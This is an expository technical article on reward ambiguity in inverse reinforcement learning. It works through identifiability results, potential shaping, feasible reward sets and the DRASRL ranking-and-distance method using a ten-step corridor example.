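# Reward ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, and whether ranking and distance losses reduce it

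## Learning a reward from demonstrations before training a policy

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state an agent can be in, each state-action pair, or each transition between states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, a person demonstrates the behaviour, for example by driving a car or playing a game, and the algorithm looks for a reward function that would account for what they did.

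People learn a reward first because good reward functions are hard to write. Roy (2024), in the thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explains that a designer chooses a reward function with particular situations in mind, but an agent exploring a large environment ends up in others, where the same function can work against the designer's aims. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), which set out the problem, gave two motives for inferring rewards. One was to model how humans and animals learn, and the other was to obtain a reward function for building an agent that does well in some domain.

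Many reward functions are usually consistent with the same demonstrations, and agents that maximise different ones may behave differently. Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning (DRASRL), a method introduced in 2023, is claimed to reduce this ambiguity and produce better agents as a result.

### States, returns and a corridor

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define it by five ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the agent needs no memory of how it got there. A policy is the agent's way of choosing: for each state, a probability for each action. Running a policy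 produces a trajectory, a recorded sequence of states and actions, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ below 1, rewards count for less the later they come. Roy's rule of thumb is that about 1/(1 − γ) steps matter, so γ = 0.99 makes the agent look roughly 100 steps ahead. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends. If every episode ends on its own, γ can be 1.

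An optimal policy has the highest expected return, and policy optimisation is training aimed at finding one. In the kind most relevant to the methods below, the agent repeatedly acts, collects rewards, and raises the probability of actions that did better than the average for that state, often over millions of steps.

We use a corridor ten steps long as a toy example throughout. At each step the agent can choose "forward" or "off". "Off" ends the episode. The tenth "forward" reaches the goal and gives a reward of 1, and every other reward is zero. There is no discounting. Only eleven trajectories are possible: the full walk, with a return of 1, and the ten walks that leave at some step, each with a return of 0. The optimal policy is to go forward every time. An agent that goes forward with probability p at each step has an expected return of p¹⁰, which is about 0.90 for p = 0.99, 0.35 for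 p = 0.9, and 0.001 for p = 0.5.

### Copying the actions instead

Behavioural cloning is a simpler way to learn from demonstrations, and it uses no reward function. It treats each demonstrated state and action as a training example, like a picture and its label in classification, and fits a policy that makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), on autonomous driving, lists ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to follow a lane, among the earliest examples.

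Behavioural cloning is appealing partly because it doesn't require a model of the environment. A learner can clone a driver, for example, without knowing how cars move. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, the transitions, and the actions under the policy. Roy takes the logarithm, which turns this product into a sum. Only the action terms depend on the policy, so the others can be ignored in the maximisation.

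Cloning's weakness appears when the cloned policy runs. A small mistake takes it to a state the demonstrator seldom visited, where it has less data and makes a larger mistake. In the corridor a single mistake is fatal, so an error rate of one in a hundred per step reduces the return by a tenth. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that low imitation error does not guarantee success when the policy runs, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy reaches. The survey also cautions against blaming imitation itself, since human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison could not.

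A second limit, which matters more here, is that a clone is trained to do what the demonstrator did, faults included. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) expect a clone to perform about as well as the demonstrator's average. Their own clones performed about that well or worse. On the Atari game Seaquest, the demonstrations averaged 524 points and the clone 530; on Enduro, the figures were 85.5 and 83.4. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the single demonstration scored 187.7 and the clone −115.9.

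A clone can, however, outperform its demonstrator when the demonstrator's mistakes are occasional and random. Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor has a one in ten chance of stepping off by accident at each step. A clone that reproduces those probabilities reaches the goal 35% of the time, as the demonstrator does. A clone that always takes the most common action reaches it every time, because the accidents are random and the most common action is right. But if the demonstrator always leaves at the eighth step, from habit or from not knowing about the goal, the most common action at that step is wrong and cloning cannot correct it.

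### Fit the reward, freeze it, then optimise

IRL first learns a reward function from the demonstrations, then uses it to train a policy. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) credits this approach with overcoming many of cloning's problems. This is plausible because a reward function can apply in states that no demonstrator visited, and a policy trained on it can find its own way of collecting the reward. Ng and Russell also thought that the reward function is often a much more parsimonious description of behaviour than the policy. This is true in the corridor example, where a reward of 1 at the end replaces ten separate instructions.

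Some older IRL methods solve a full decision problem every time they adjust the reward, and adversarial methods train the reward and policy together. The methods discussed here learn the reward first and then train a policy. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the T-REX algorithm, calls these steps reward inference and policy optimization. In the first, a neural network learns to give higher total reward to trajectories that are ranked higher. In the second, the network stays fixed and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on its output.

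DRASRL has the same structure. In *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) first train a policy by cloning the demonstrations. They use this policy only to generate trajectories of graded quality, by corrupting it with random actions. They then fit the reward to those trajectories before training the final policy.

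Because the stages are separate, the first takes little computation. Given a ranking, fitting the reward is a supervised classification problem that needs no access to the environment. But nothing in the second stage can correct errors in the fitted reward. The agent sees where its actions lead but never observes the true reward, so it can only optimize the fitted one. This optimization is extensive. For their simulated robots, Li and colleagues fit the reward model for 150 iterations and then train the policy against it for 10 million steps.

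Suppose the first stage learns each reward in the corridor as exactly 0.12 below its true value. The full walk then has a fitted return of 1 − 10 × 0.12 = −0.2, while stepping off at once has a fitted return of −0.12. A perfect optimiser therefore leaves at the first step and earns nothing. Its regret, the true return lost by following this policy instead of the best one, is 1, the maximum possible. If each reward were 0.10 too low instead, the full walk would have a fitted return of 0 and leaving at once would have −0.10, so the regret would be zero. Small errors add up along a trajectory, but they cause regret only if they change which trajectory has the highest fitted return.

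(The example is a little less artificial than it looks. What the second stage maximises is often a processed version of the fitted reward. For the robots, Li and colleagues subtract a running mean and divide by the standard deviation, then add a penalty on the robot's effort; for Atari games they pass each reward through a function that squashes it into the range from 0 to 1. Where an episode can end early, shifting all rewards up or down changes how much it pays to keep going.)

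Optimisation also tends to make errors worse because it favours options that are overrated. Gammelli and colleagues make this point about learned dynamics models, where a planner favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts to be better than they are. The same reasoning applies to a learned reward. If it overrates some odd behaviour, the error does little harm on the recorded trajectories, where the behaviour never occurs, but a lot of harm once a policy can earn reward by producing it.

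Brown, Goo and Niekum give a condition under which the learned policy is sure to beat the demonstrations, for rewards that are weighted sums of features of the state. In simplified notation:

J(best) − J(demos) > g + 2e / (1 − γ)

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, which is the true return of the best policy minus the average true return of the demonstrations. On the right, e is the largest error of the fitted reward in any state, and g is the largest gap between the learned policy and the best one in how much of any feature they accumulate. With γ = 0.99, e is multiplied by 200. A bad first stage can inflate both terms, since g can include error from either stage: even a flawless optimiser will end up far from the best policy if it is given a wrong reward.

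The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in practice a poorly fitted reward can produce either a bad policy or a good one. With T-REX, Brown, Goo and colleagues found that the fitted reward tracked the true score poorly on the Atari game Hero, and the resulting policy scored 0 where the best demonstration had scored 13,235. The fit was also poor on Q\*bert, but the policy scored over 32,000 against a best demonstration of 800 because it happened to find a repeatable trick for scoring points that no demonstration contained. The accuracy required also depends on the task. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reports that learning to pick up and place an object with a simulated robot arm required an exceptionally accurate reward function.

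### Demonstrators who fall short

Copying demonstrations well would often be enough if they were always expert and plentiful, but frequently they are neither. Expert data are expensive in robotics and driving, and some people who know exactly what they want a robot to do can't demonstrate it by guiding the robot's arm. These limits motivate research on learning from sub-optimal demonstrations, with the aim of outperforming the demonstrator. Brown, Goo and Niekum define outperforming in a weaker sense, where the learned policy has a higher expected return than the demonstrations' average, and a stronger sense, where it has a higher expected return than the best single demonstration, with return measured under the true reward in both cases.

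Inferring a reward does not automatically produce a policy that outperforms the demonstrations. Much of IRL looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations appear close to optimal. If they are poor, such a reward favours poor behaviour, and a policy trained on it reproduces that behaviour. Brown, Goo and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to look for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

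The first stage must therefore learn a reward function that holds beyond the data. In the corridor example, the demonstrator never gets past the eighth step, so no recorded trajectory contains the ninth or tenth "forward". Training a policy to reach the goal requires sensible reward values for those two steps, but the demonstrations provide no way to check those values. Two reward functions can give the same values on every recorded walk but different values for the last two steps, and one may lead the agent to the goal while the other leads it to leave early. This ambiguity would be harmless if the learner only had to match the demonstrator, but it becomes a practical problem when the learner is meant to do better.

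### The claim

DRASRL is designed to reduce reward ambiguity. Earlier methods, such as T-REX, learn from rankings of which trajectories are better than others. Li and colleagues argue that rankings leave out how much better one trajectory is than another, so they add a second training loss to supply that information. They make three arguments for their method, the first two about the reward and the third about the policy.

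1. Rankings leave ambiguity. Several reward functions can put the trajectories in the same correct order and still differ in the returns they give them, so a loss that uses only the order cannot choose among them.
2. Distance information removes more of it. A loss that also uses how far apart two trajectories are, which Li and colleagues measure by the distance between the policies that produced them, narrows the choice further than the ranking alone.
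3. The resulting reward trains better policies. In the paper's words, reducing the ambiguity in this way leads to "improved downstream optimization of the policy".

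## Why many reward functions explain the same demonstrations

Demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous even when the demonstrator never errs, recordings are unlimited, and the learner knows exactly how the environment responds to each action. Ng and Russell studied this case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and worked out which reward functions make the observed policy optimal. The set of such functions is large, a problem they called degeneracy.

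### The condition a reward has to meet

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, so that a reward function is a list R with one number per state. Let P_a be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent takes action a, and let P_π be the same table for an agent that follows the demonstrated policy π. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's result: π is optimal if and only if, for every action a and in every state,

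(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives each state's value, the discounted return an agent can expect from there if it follows π. Multiplying by P_π averages these values over the states that the demonstrated action may lead to, and multiplying by P_a does the same for action a. So the demonstrated action must lead to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows, in deriving the condition, that the current state's reward drops out of the comparison because the agent collects it whatever it does.

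If every reward is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. Because the inequalities are linear, the sum of two rewards that satisfy them also satisfies them.

The corridor has no discounting and its rewards belong to actions, so its version of the condition looks a little different. Write f_k for the reward of going forward after k steps, and o_k for the reward of "off" at the same point. Always going forward is optimal when

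f_k + f_(k+1) + … + f_9 ≥ o_k, for each k from 0 to 9

These are ten inequalities on twenty numbers. The true reward satisfies them, but so does a reward of zero everywhere. A reward of −1 for every "forward" and −100 for every "off" also satisfies them, since it penalizes leaving the corridor more than continuing along it. A walker with any of these rewards can go to the end and produce identical recordings.

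Ng and Russell responded with a rule that selects from the set the reward under which the demonstrated policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The version Amin and Singh use also subtracts a penalty on the size of the rewards. When they set its weight near 1 in their experiments, the rule began to select the all-zero reward. Such a rule can be sensible, but it adds the designer's preference without adding evidence about the demonstrator.

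### Changes that leave the behaviour as it was

Constant rewards are the simplest source of ambiguity. An agent that gets the same reward everywhere is indifferent between all policies, so it may follow the demonstrated one. Amin and Singh point out that no amount of further observation can rule out this kind of agent. Because an indifferent agent can imitate any agent with real aims, an algorithm that always recognised indifferent agents would also misjudge agents with real aims. They therefore require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward is not constant.

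Adding a constant to a reward also makes no difference in their setting, where the process never ends. It does make a difference in the corridor, as the earlier shift of 0.12 showed, because a constant cancels out of the comparison only when all trajectories are equally long.

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant is harmless more generally. Doubling every reward, for example, doubles every return and leaves the best policy unchanged. Amin and Singh remove the ambiguity due to scaling and adding a constant by rescaling each reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). They regard this ambiguity as superficial because, in their setting, rewards that differ only in these ways produce the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment.

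Potential shaping is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards that a designer might add to help an agent. Extra rewards can backfire: if a robot earns a bonus for each step towards a goal and pays nothing for stepping back, it can shuttle back and forth and collect the bonus forever. Shaping avoids this by assigning each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changing the reward for a move from s to s′ to

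R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If terminal states have potential 0, the return of every trajectory from a given start changes by the same amount, −Φ(start), so the policies keep the same order.

In the corridor, let the potential be k/10 after k steps and 0 once the episode has ended, whether at the goal or by leaving. The rewards change as follows.

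| Steps already taken | "Forward", original | "Off", original | "Forward", shaped | "Off", shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 to 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 to −0.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

The shaped reward leaves the returns of all eleven trajectories unchanged. It lowers the reward for the last "forward" from 1 to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, but the full walk now collects ten rewards of 0.1, so its return is still 1. A walker who leaves after k steps collects k/10 and then loses k/10, so the return is still 0.

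These two rewards give the walker different motives. One rewards only reaching the goal, while the other rewards each step but takes back the total if the walker leaves early. The walker goes to the end under both, so demonstrations cannot distinguish them. Rankings of full trajectories can't either, because the full walk ranks first and the ten exits tie under both rewards. Even the exact return of every trajectory would not help, because it is the same under both.

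Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping and positive scaling can, in some environment, produce an optimal policy that is suboptimal under the original reward. In a single known environment, many other changes leave the optimal policy the same. For example, suppose the only change to the original corridor is that "off" after three steps gives a reward of 0.5. No combination of shaping and scaling produces this reward, but going forward every time is still optimal because the goal gives 1. If the goal gave only 0.4, the change would alter the optimal policy.

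Another kind of freedom arises when the reward depends on which state an action leads to. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) calls it S′-redistribution, after the usual symbol for the next state. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 2 have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1. The agent chooses before it knows the outcome, so only the average affects its choice. Rewards for impossible moves can take any value. In the corridor, each action has only one possible outcome, so this freedom covers only impossible moves, such as a jump from the third step to the goal. It disappears if the learner considers only rewards that depend only on the state and action.

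A learner can also infer little from demonstrations about rewards in states that the demonstrator never visits. If the learner assumes that the walker who always leaves at the eighth step is acting optimally, the last "forward" could have a reward of 0 or −50. It could even have a reward of 100, provided that the eighth "forward", which the walker also never takes, has a reward below −100. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that rewards in unvisited states are effectively unconstrained, except that the moves leading there may need rewards low enough to explain why the demonstrator stayed away.

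### What the demonstrator's mistakes reveal

How much ambiguity remains depends on how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. Skalse and colleagues compare three models of this, assuming that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy completely.

An optimal demonstrator reveals the least about the reward. Skalse and colleagues consider one who takes every optimal action some of the time, so that ties are visible. The demonstrations then show which actions are best in each state but not by how much. One can build another reward that fits by choosing any number Ψ(s) as the value of each state, then setting rewards so that the expected reward of each optimal action, plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state, equals Ψ(s). For every other action, the same sum must be smaller than Ψ(s), by any amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that this method generates exactly the rewards that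 fit. These include the rewards produced by shaping and scaling, as well as the one that gives 0.5 for leaving after three steps.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes, but makes those that lose more return less often. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage, meaning how much return it gains or loses compared with acting optimally, and β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. In the corridor, going forward yields 1 more than leaving at every step, so with β = ln 9, or about 2.2, the demonstrator goes forward 90% of the time. How often it makes mistakes depends on the size of this gap. If the reward for "off" after three steps were 0.5, the gap there would be 0.5 and the demonstrator would go forward only 75% of the time. If all rewards doubled, it would go forward about 99% of the time at every step. A learner who knows β can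 therefore tell these rewards from the original.

The shaped reward still cannot be told apart from the original. After k steps, going forward is worth 1 − k/10 and leaving is worth −k/10. The difference is still 1, so the demonstrator goes forward 90% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states.

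They prove the same for the third model, the maximum-causal-entropy (MCE) policy. This demonstrator maximises expected return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. When each action has only one possible outcome, as in the corridor, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(β × return). With β = ln 9, the full walk has weight 9 and each of the ten exits has weight 1, so the demonstrator reaches the goal in 9/19 of its attempts, or 47%. With the same reward and β, the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator reaches it 35% of the time. Shaping doesn't change any of the returns in the corridor, so it doesn't change the MCE demonstrator's probabilities either.

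Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an explicit formula for every reward that fits an MCE policy. In their notation λ is 1/β, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to s′:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The function v can be anything, and each choice of v gives exactly one reward. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only k − 1 independent probabilities per state, because the probabilities must sum to 1, so n numbers remain free. In the corridor, the learner must find twenty rewards from ten independent probabilities, and the missing ten numbers are the values of the ten states. According to Cao and colleagues, the ambiguity arises because an agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the future it leads to, and its behaviour in one environment mixes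 the two.

Economists knew a version of this earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the shaping result to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work and describes two normalisations, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, that single out a reward. A normalisation is an extra assumption that fixes the free numbers. For example, if a learner in the corridor assumes that leaving always gives a reward of 0, the forward rewards follow from the policy, which rules out the shaped alternative. Only the assumption rules it out, since a demonstrator who had the shaped reward would produce the same data.

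All these results assume unlimited data. A noisy demonstrator eventually visits every state it can reach, but this may take many demonstrations. A walker who goes forward half the time reaches the tenth step of the corridor about once in 512 attempts, so a hundred recordings would probably contain no information about the decision made there, which is the most important one in the corridor.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

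The results also assume that the learner has the right model of how behaviour depends on the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a separate difficulty. Every IRL algorithm needs such a model, but the real relationship between what people want and what they do is very complicated. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) considers two functions from rewards to policies, the one the learner assumes and the one that produced the behaviour, and asks how much they can differ before the learned reward is too far from the truth.

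In the corridor, a moderate difference between the demonstrator and the learner's model moderately distorts the inferred reward. Suppose the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and goes forward 90% of the time at each step, but the learner fits an MCE model with the correct β. The demonstrator leaves at the first step in 10% of attempts and at the tenth and last step in only 3.9%. Under the MCE model, rarer trajectories must have lower returns, so the learner infers that leaving at the last step is worth 0.43 less than leaving at the first, when both are really worth 0. It also infers that the full walk is worth only 0.57 more than leaving at the first step, when the true difference is 1. The full walk still has the highest inferred return, so a policy trained on this reward would reach the goal.

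A habitual mistake is worse because it can rule out the true reward. Suppose the walker always leaves at the eighth step and the learner assumes that this is optimal. Under the true reward, going on is worth 1 and leaving is worth 0, so the true reward doesn't fit the data. More recordings of the same habit would only reinforce the error, which is a separate problem from having too many rewards that fit.

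The discount factor is part of the model too. Skalse and Abate prove that if an IRL method cannot distinguish rewards that differ by shaping under one discount factor, and the policy's performance depends on another, then the method also cannot detect some consequential change to the reward. This holds for any starting reward in all but trivial environments, and the change can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose every state in the corridor has a potential of 2 and shaping is applied with γ = 0.9. The first nine "forward" actions now give a reward of −0.2 each, the last gives −1, and "off" gives −2. With returns discounted at 0.9, every trajectory's return falls by exactly 2, so the ordering of trajectories is unchanged. Without discounting, the full walk returns −2.8 and leaving at once returns −2. An agent trained on this reward without discounting therefore leaves immediately, and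 its regret is 1.

Skalse and colleagues, citing Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), describe IRL as inverting a model of the expert's planning algorithm. The reward is even harder to identify without such a model, because the same observations then have to determine both the algorithm and the reward. A walker who always reaches the goal may be maximising return with a reward of 1 at the goal, minimising return with a reward of −1 there, or walking forward out of habit whatever the reward is. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so more recordings would not distinguish them, but an agent trained to maximise the second reward would avoid the goal. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help much, since "maximise" and "minimise" are about equally simple. The learner therefore needs an assumption about the demonstrator's competence that doesn't come from the data.

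### Watching the same demonstrator elsewhere

Given a demonstrator model, observing the demonstrator in more than one environment can remove ambiguity that no amount of data from a single environment can. For example, shortening the two walkers' corridor so that the episode ends after five steps distinguishes the original reward from the shaped one, which the long corridor could not do. Under the original reward, a Boltzmann-rational walker receives nothing in the short corridor whatever it does, so it is indifferent and goes forward half the time. Under the shaped reward, it receives 0.5 for taking five steps and 0 for leaving early, so with β = ln 9 it goes forward 75% of the time. The short corridor would not reveal shaping confined to the sixth step and beyond, because the episode ends before then.

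Amin and Singh built an algorithm on this idea for optimal agents. They first assume the experimenter can design any environment. The experimenter finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent switches, which reveals how good the state is. Each environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments required grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.

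A more realistic experimenter can only put up walls in a 10 × 10 maze. In the simulations, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's reward was above 5 even for the best combination of maze and settings, so the learner had hardly located the square with the highest reward. After 25 mazes, each chosen to shrink the set of rewards that fit the behavior as much as possible, the error was 0.27. With 25 mazes picked at random, the error was 0.97 at best, a level the chosen mazes reached after 16. The simulated agents acted optimally in every maze and the learner could see their whole policy, so the results are little evidence of how people would behave in 25 unfamiliar mazes.

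Two environments can be enough to identify the reward if the demonstrators are noisy. Cao and colleagues consider two MCE agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Their formula gives the reward in terms of each agent's unknown values. Since the agents share a reward, the two expressions must be equal, which gives one equation for every state-action pair. If the environments differ enough for these equations to fix the values, the reward is determined up to a constant. Because λ is assumed known, the scale is determined too, which was not possible with Amin and Singh's optimal agents. But if the environments are nearly alike, the equations are close to redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

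A deadline can sometimes replace a second environment. An agent that cares about the future behaves differently as its time runs out, and Cao and colleagues show that these changes can identify a reward that stays the same over time. Their proof requires, among other things, that there be some fixed number of moves after which the agent could be in any state. The corridor doesn't meet this condition because an agent that moves forward can't return to an earlier step.

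In DRASRL, the graded trajectories for each task all come from a single environment, so the method can narrow the set of possible reward functions only by comparing those trajectories, not by using variation between environments.

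## The feasible reward set and what counts as narrowing it

The feasible reward set contains every reward that fits the data. To judge whether comparing trajectories reduces ambiguity, one needs to know what this set contains before and after the comparison. Shrinking the set does not always improve the policy, and some methods that seem to shrink it leave it unchanged.

### The set and its constraints

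Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the feasible reward set for an optimal demonstrator in tasks with a fixed number of steps. A reward belongs to the set if all its values lie between −1 and 1 and no action has a positive advantage over the demonstrated policy, meaning that an agent never gains by taking a different action once and then following the demonstrator. These are Ng and Russell's inequalities, applied to rewards that depend on actions.

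Every member of the set also has an explicit form:

r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − A(s, a)

V(s) is the value of state s, and E[V(s′)] is the average value of the states the action may lead to. A(s, a) is the loss from taking action a in state s, which is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and zero or more for all others. The two V terms are the familiar ambiguity from potential shaping. The A term adds more ambiguity, because it can make undemonstrated actions worse by any amount.

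In the corridor, let V_k be the value after k steps and A_k the loss from leaving there. The rewards for "forward" and "off" are then

f_k = V_k − V_(k+1) and o_k = V_k − A_k, with V_10 = 0

Under the true reward, every value V_k and every loss A_k is 1. The shaped reward from the previous section keeps the losses at 1, but its values fall from 1 at the start to 0.1 before the last step. Under the zero reward, all values and losses are 0. All three rewards are feasible because none of the losses is negative.

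Computing the feasible set requires knowing where every action leads, including actions the demonstrator never takes. A fixed batch of recordings may not show this. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes work on that case, in which the learner instead estimates the tightest subset and superset of the feasible set that the data allow.

### Contradicting, assuming and choosing

People say that a method "reduces ambiguity" in three different cases: the data rule out some rewards, the designer excludes some by assumption, or the method picks one reward from the feasible set without shrinking the set. Only in the first case does the learner gain information about the demonstrator's reward.

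Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the first case as an intersection. Each piece of feedback, such as a demonstration or a comparison, is consistent with a set of rewards, and the feasible set contains the rewards consistent with all the feedback. More feedback can therefore shrink the feasible set but never enlarge it. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone if each can distinguish some rewards that the other cannot. They add that most sources seem to have similar ambiguities when the environment is fixed, which limits what a learner can gain by combining them.

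Assumptions can be harder to notice. Metelli and colleagues count the zero reward as feasible because always going forward is one of its optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues assume that an optimal demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time. With the zero reward, such a demonstrator would sometimes leave the corridor, so a walker who never leaves cannot have that reward. The recordings are the same in both cases, but the conclusions differ because of an assumption about how people break ties.

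Choosing a reward from the feasible set doesn't narrow the set, but the choice can greatly affect the policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) groups existing methods by how they handle this choice. Some optimise an arbitrary feasible reward, which works well if that reward is close to the true one. Others seek the policy that does least badly under the most unfavourable feasible reward. A third group minimises the average shortfall over the set.

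The policy with the smallest average shortfall is the one that is optimal for the average reward, or centroid. This is because the best achievable return under each reward does not depend on the learner's policy, and a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards. In the corridor, suppose the values V_k are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the losses A_k evenly between 0 and 1. The centroid then gives 0 for every "forward" and −0.5 for every "off". This is not the true reward, but a policy trained on it reaches the goal. The learner has avoided the zero reward even though it is still in the feasible set.

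The feasible set is unbounded, so it is hard to decide which rewards to average over. A common choice is to weight all rewards between −1 and 1 equally, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies over others before any data arrive. For example, suppose a walker in a two-step corridor can go forward or leave at each step, and the four rewards are drawn at random from this range. Going forward at the first step is optimal about 64% of the time, because only going forward gives the walker a second choice. They instead use a bounded set of rewards that makes the possible demonstrated policies equally likely, and derive a formula for the centroid of the feasible part of that set.

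Training always produces a single fitted network, so an improvement after adding a second loss could have any of three causes. The second loss may have added information that rules out some rewards, imposed an assumption that happens to be right, or led training to select a better reward from the same feasible set.

### How to measure the size of the set

One possible measure of a set of rewards is its volume. A corridor reward consists of twenty numbers, so it is a point in twenty-dimensional space, and a set of rewards may fill part of that space. A second measure is the set's diameter, the largest difference between any two members in a single number. A third is the worst regret an agent can suffer by optimising a member of the set. These measures give conflicting results even in the corridor.

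| Set of rewards | Volume | Diameter | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true reward and the zero reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shaped versions of the true reward, with potentials from −100 to 100 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| All feasible rewards with values from −1 to 1 | Above 0 | 2 | 1 |
| All feasible rewards with values from −1 to 1, except those with ties | Unchanged | 2 | 0 |

The set in the first row has only two members, but one of them is the zero reward. Every policy is optimal for it, including leaving at once, so it permits a regret of 1. The second row contains infinitely many rewards, some of them hundreds of units apart, and an agent trained on any of them walks to the goal. (Its volume is zero because it has only ten free numbers, like a flat sheet in a room.)

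The last two rows show why volume is a poor guide to regret. If the demonstrator is optimal and the environment stays the same, a feasible reward can cause regret in the corridor only if it makes going on and leaving equally good at some step. Rewards with such ties lie on the boundary of the feasible set, and the boundary has zero volume. Removing them therefore eliminates all the regret without changing the volume. A method could also discard half the volume but keep the ties, so regret would still be possible.

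This assumes a perfect optimiser. A real one may also fail when going forward is better by only 0.001, so rewards close to a tie are risky too, and the set of these rewards has nonzero volume. Even so, a method's value depends on which rewards it removes, and we can infer little about that from the fraction removed.

Metelli and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance to compare the true feasible set with a learner's estimate of it. This is the largest distance from any member of either set to its nearest counterpart in the other. The distance between two rewards can be measured by the difference in their values or by the return lost by optimising one when the other is true. They prove that an estimate that is accurate in reward values is also accurate in return lost, with an error that grows in proportion to the number of steps. The converse is false, because the shaped rewards can have very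 different values without any loss of return.

The loss that can result from a feasible set also depends on how the learner uses it. In their paper on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli choose the policy whose largest loss over all feasible rewards is as small as possible, and call that loss the uninformativeness of the data. It is zero for an optimal walker in an unchanged corridor, because always going forward is optimal under every feasible reward. A learner that picks one reward and optimises it can still pick the zero reward and lose everything. The robust policy here copies the demonstrator, so the reward becomes useful only when the demonstrator is suboptimal or the environment changes. If the learner must output a reward instead of a policy, the most robust choice may lie outside the feasible set.

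### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues ask how much ambiguity a given use of the reward can tolerate. Let f(R) be what the data would reveal if R were the true reward, and g(R) what the learner wants to compute, such as the optimal policies. The use tolerates the ambiguity if, for any two rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Shaping meets this condition when the learner wants an optimal policy for the corridor. Learning which shaped version is correct would shrink the feasible set without changing the policy. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity of most data sources is harmless for someone who only wants an optimal policy in the same environment, though noiseless comparisons of trajectories are an exception.

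Lazzati and Metelli criticise the condition for being all-or-nothing and find it hard to check except in simple cases. A set fails whether its worst member causes the agent a loss of 0.001 or a total loss. Worst-case loss distinguishes these failures, and it can show partial progress when new data make a harmful set less harmful.

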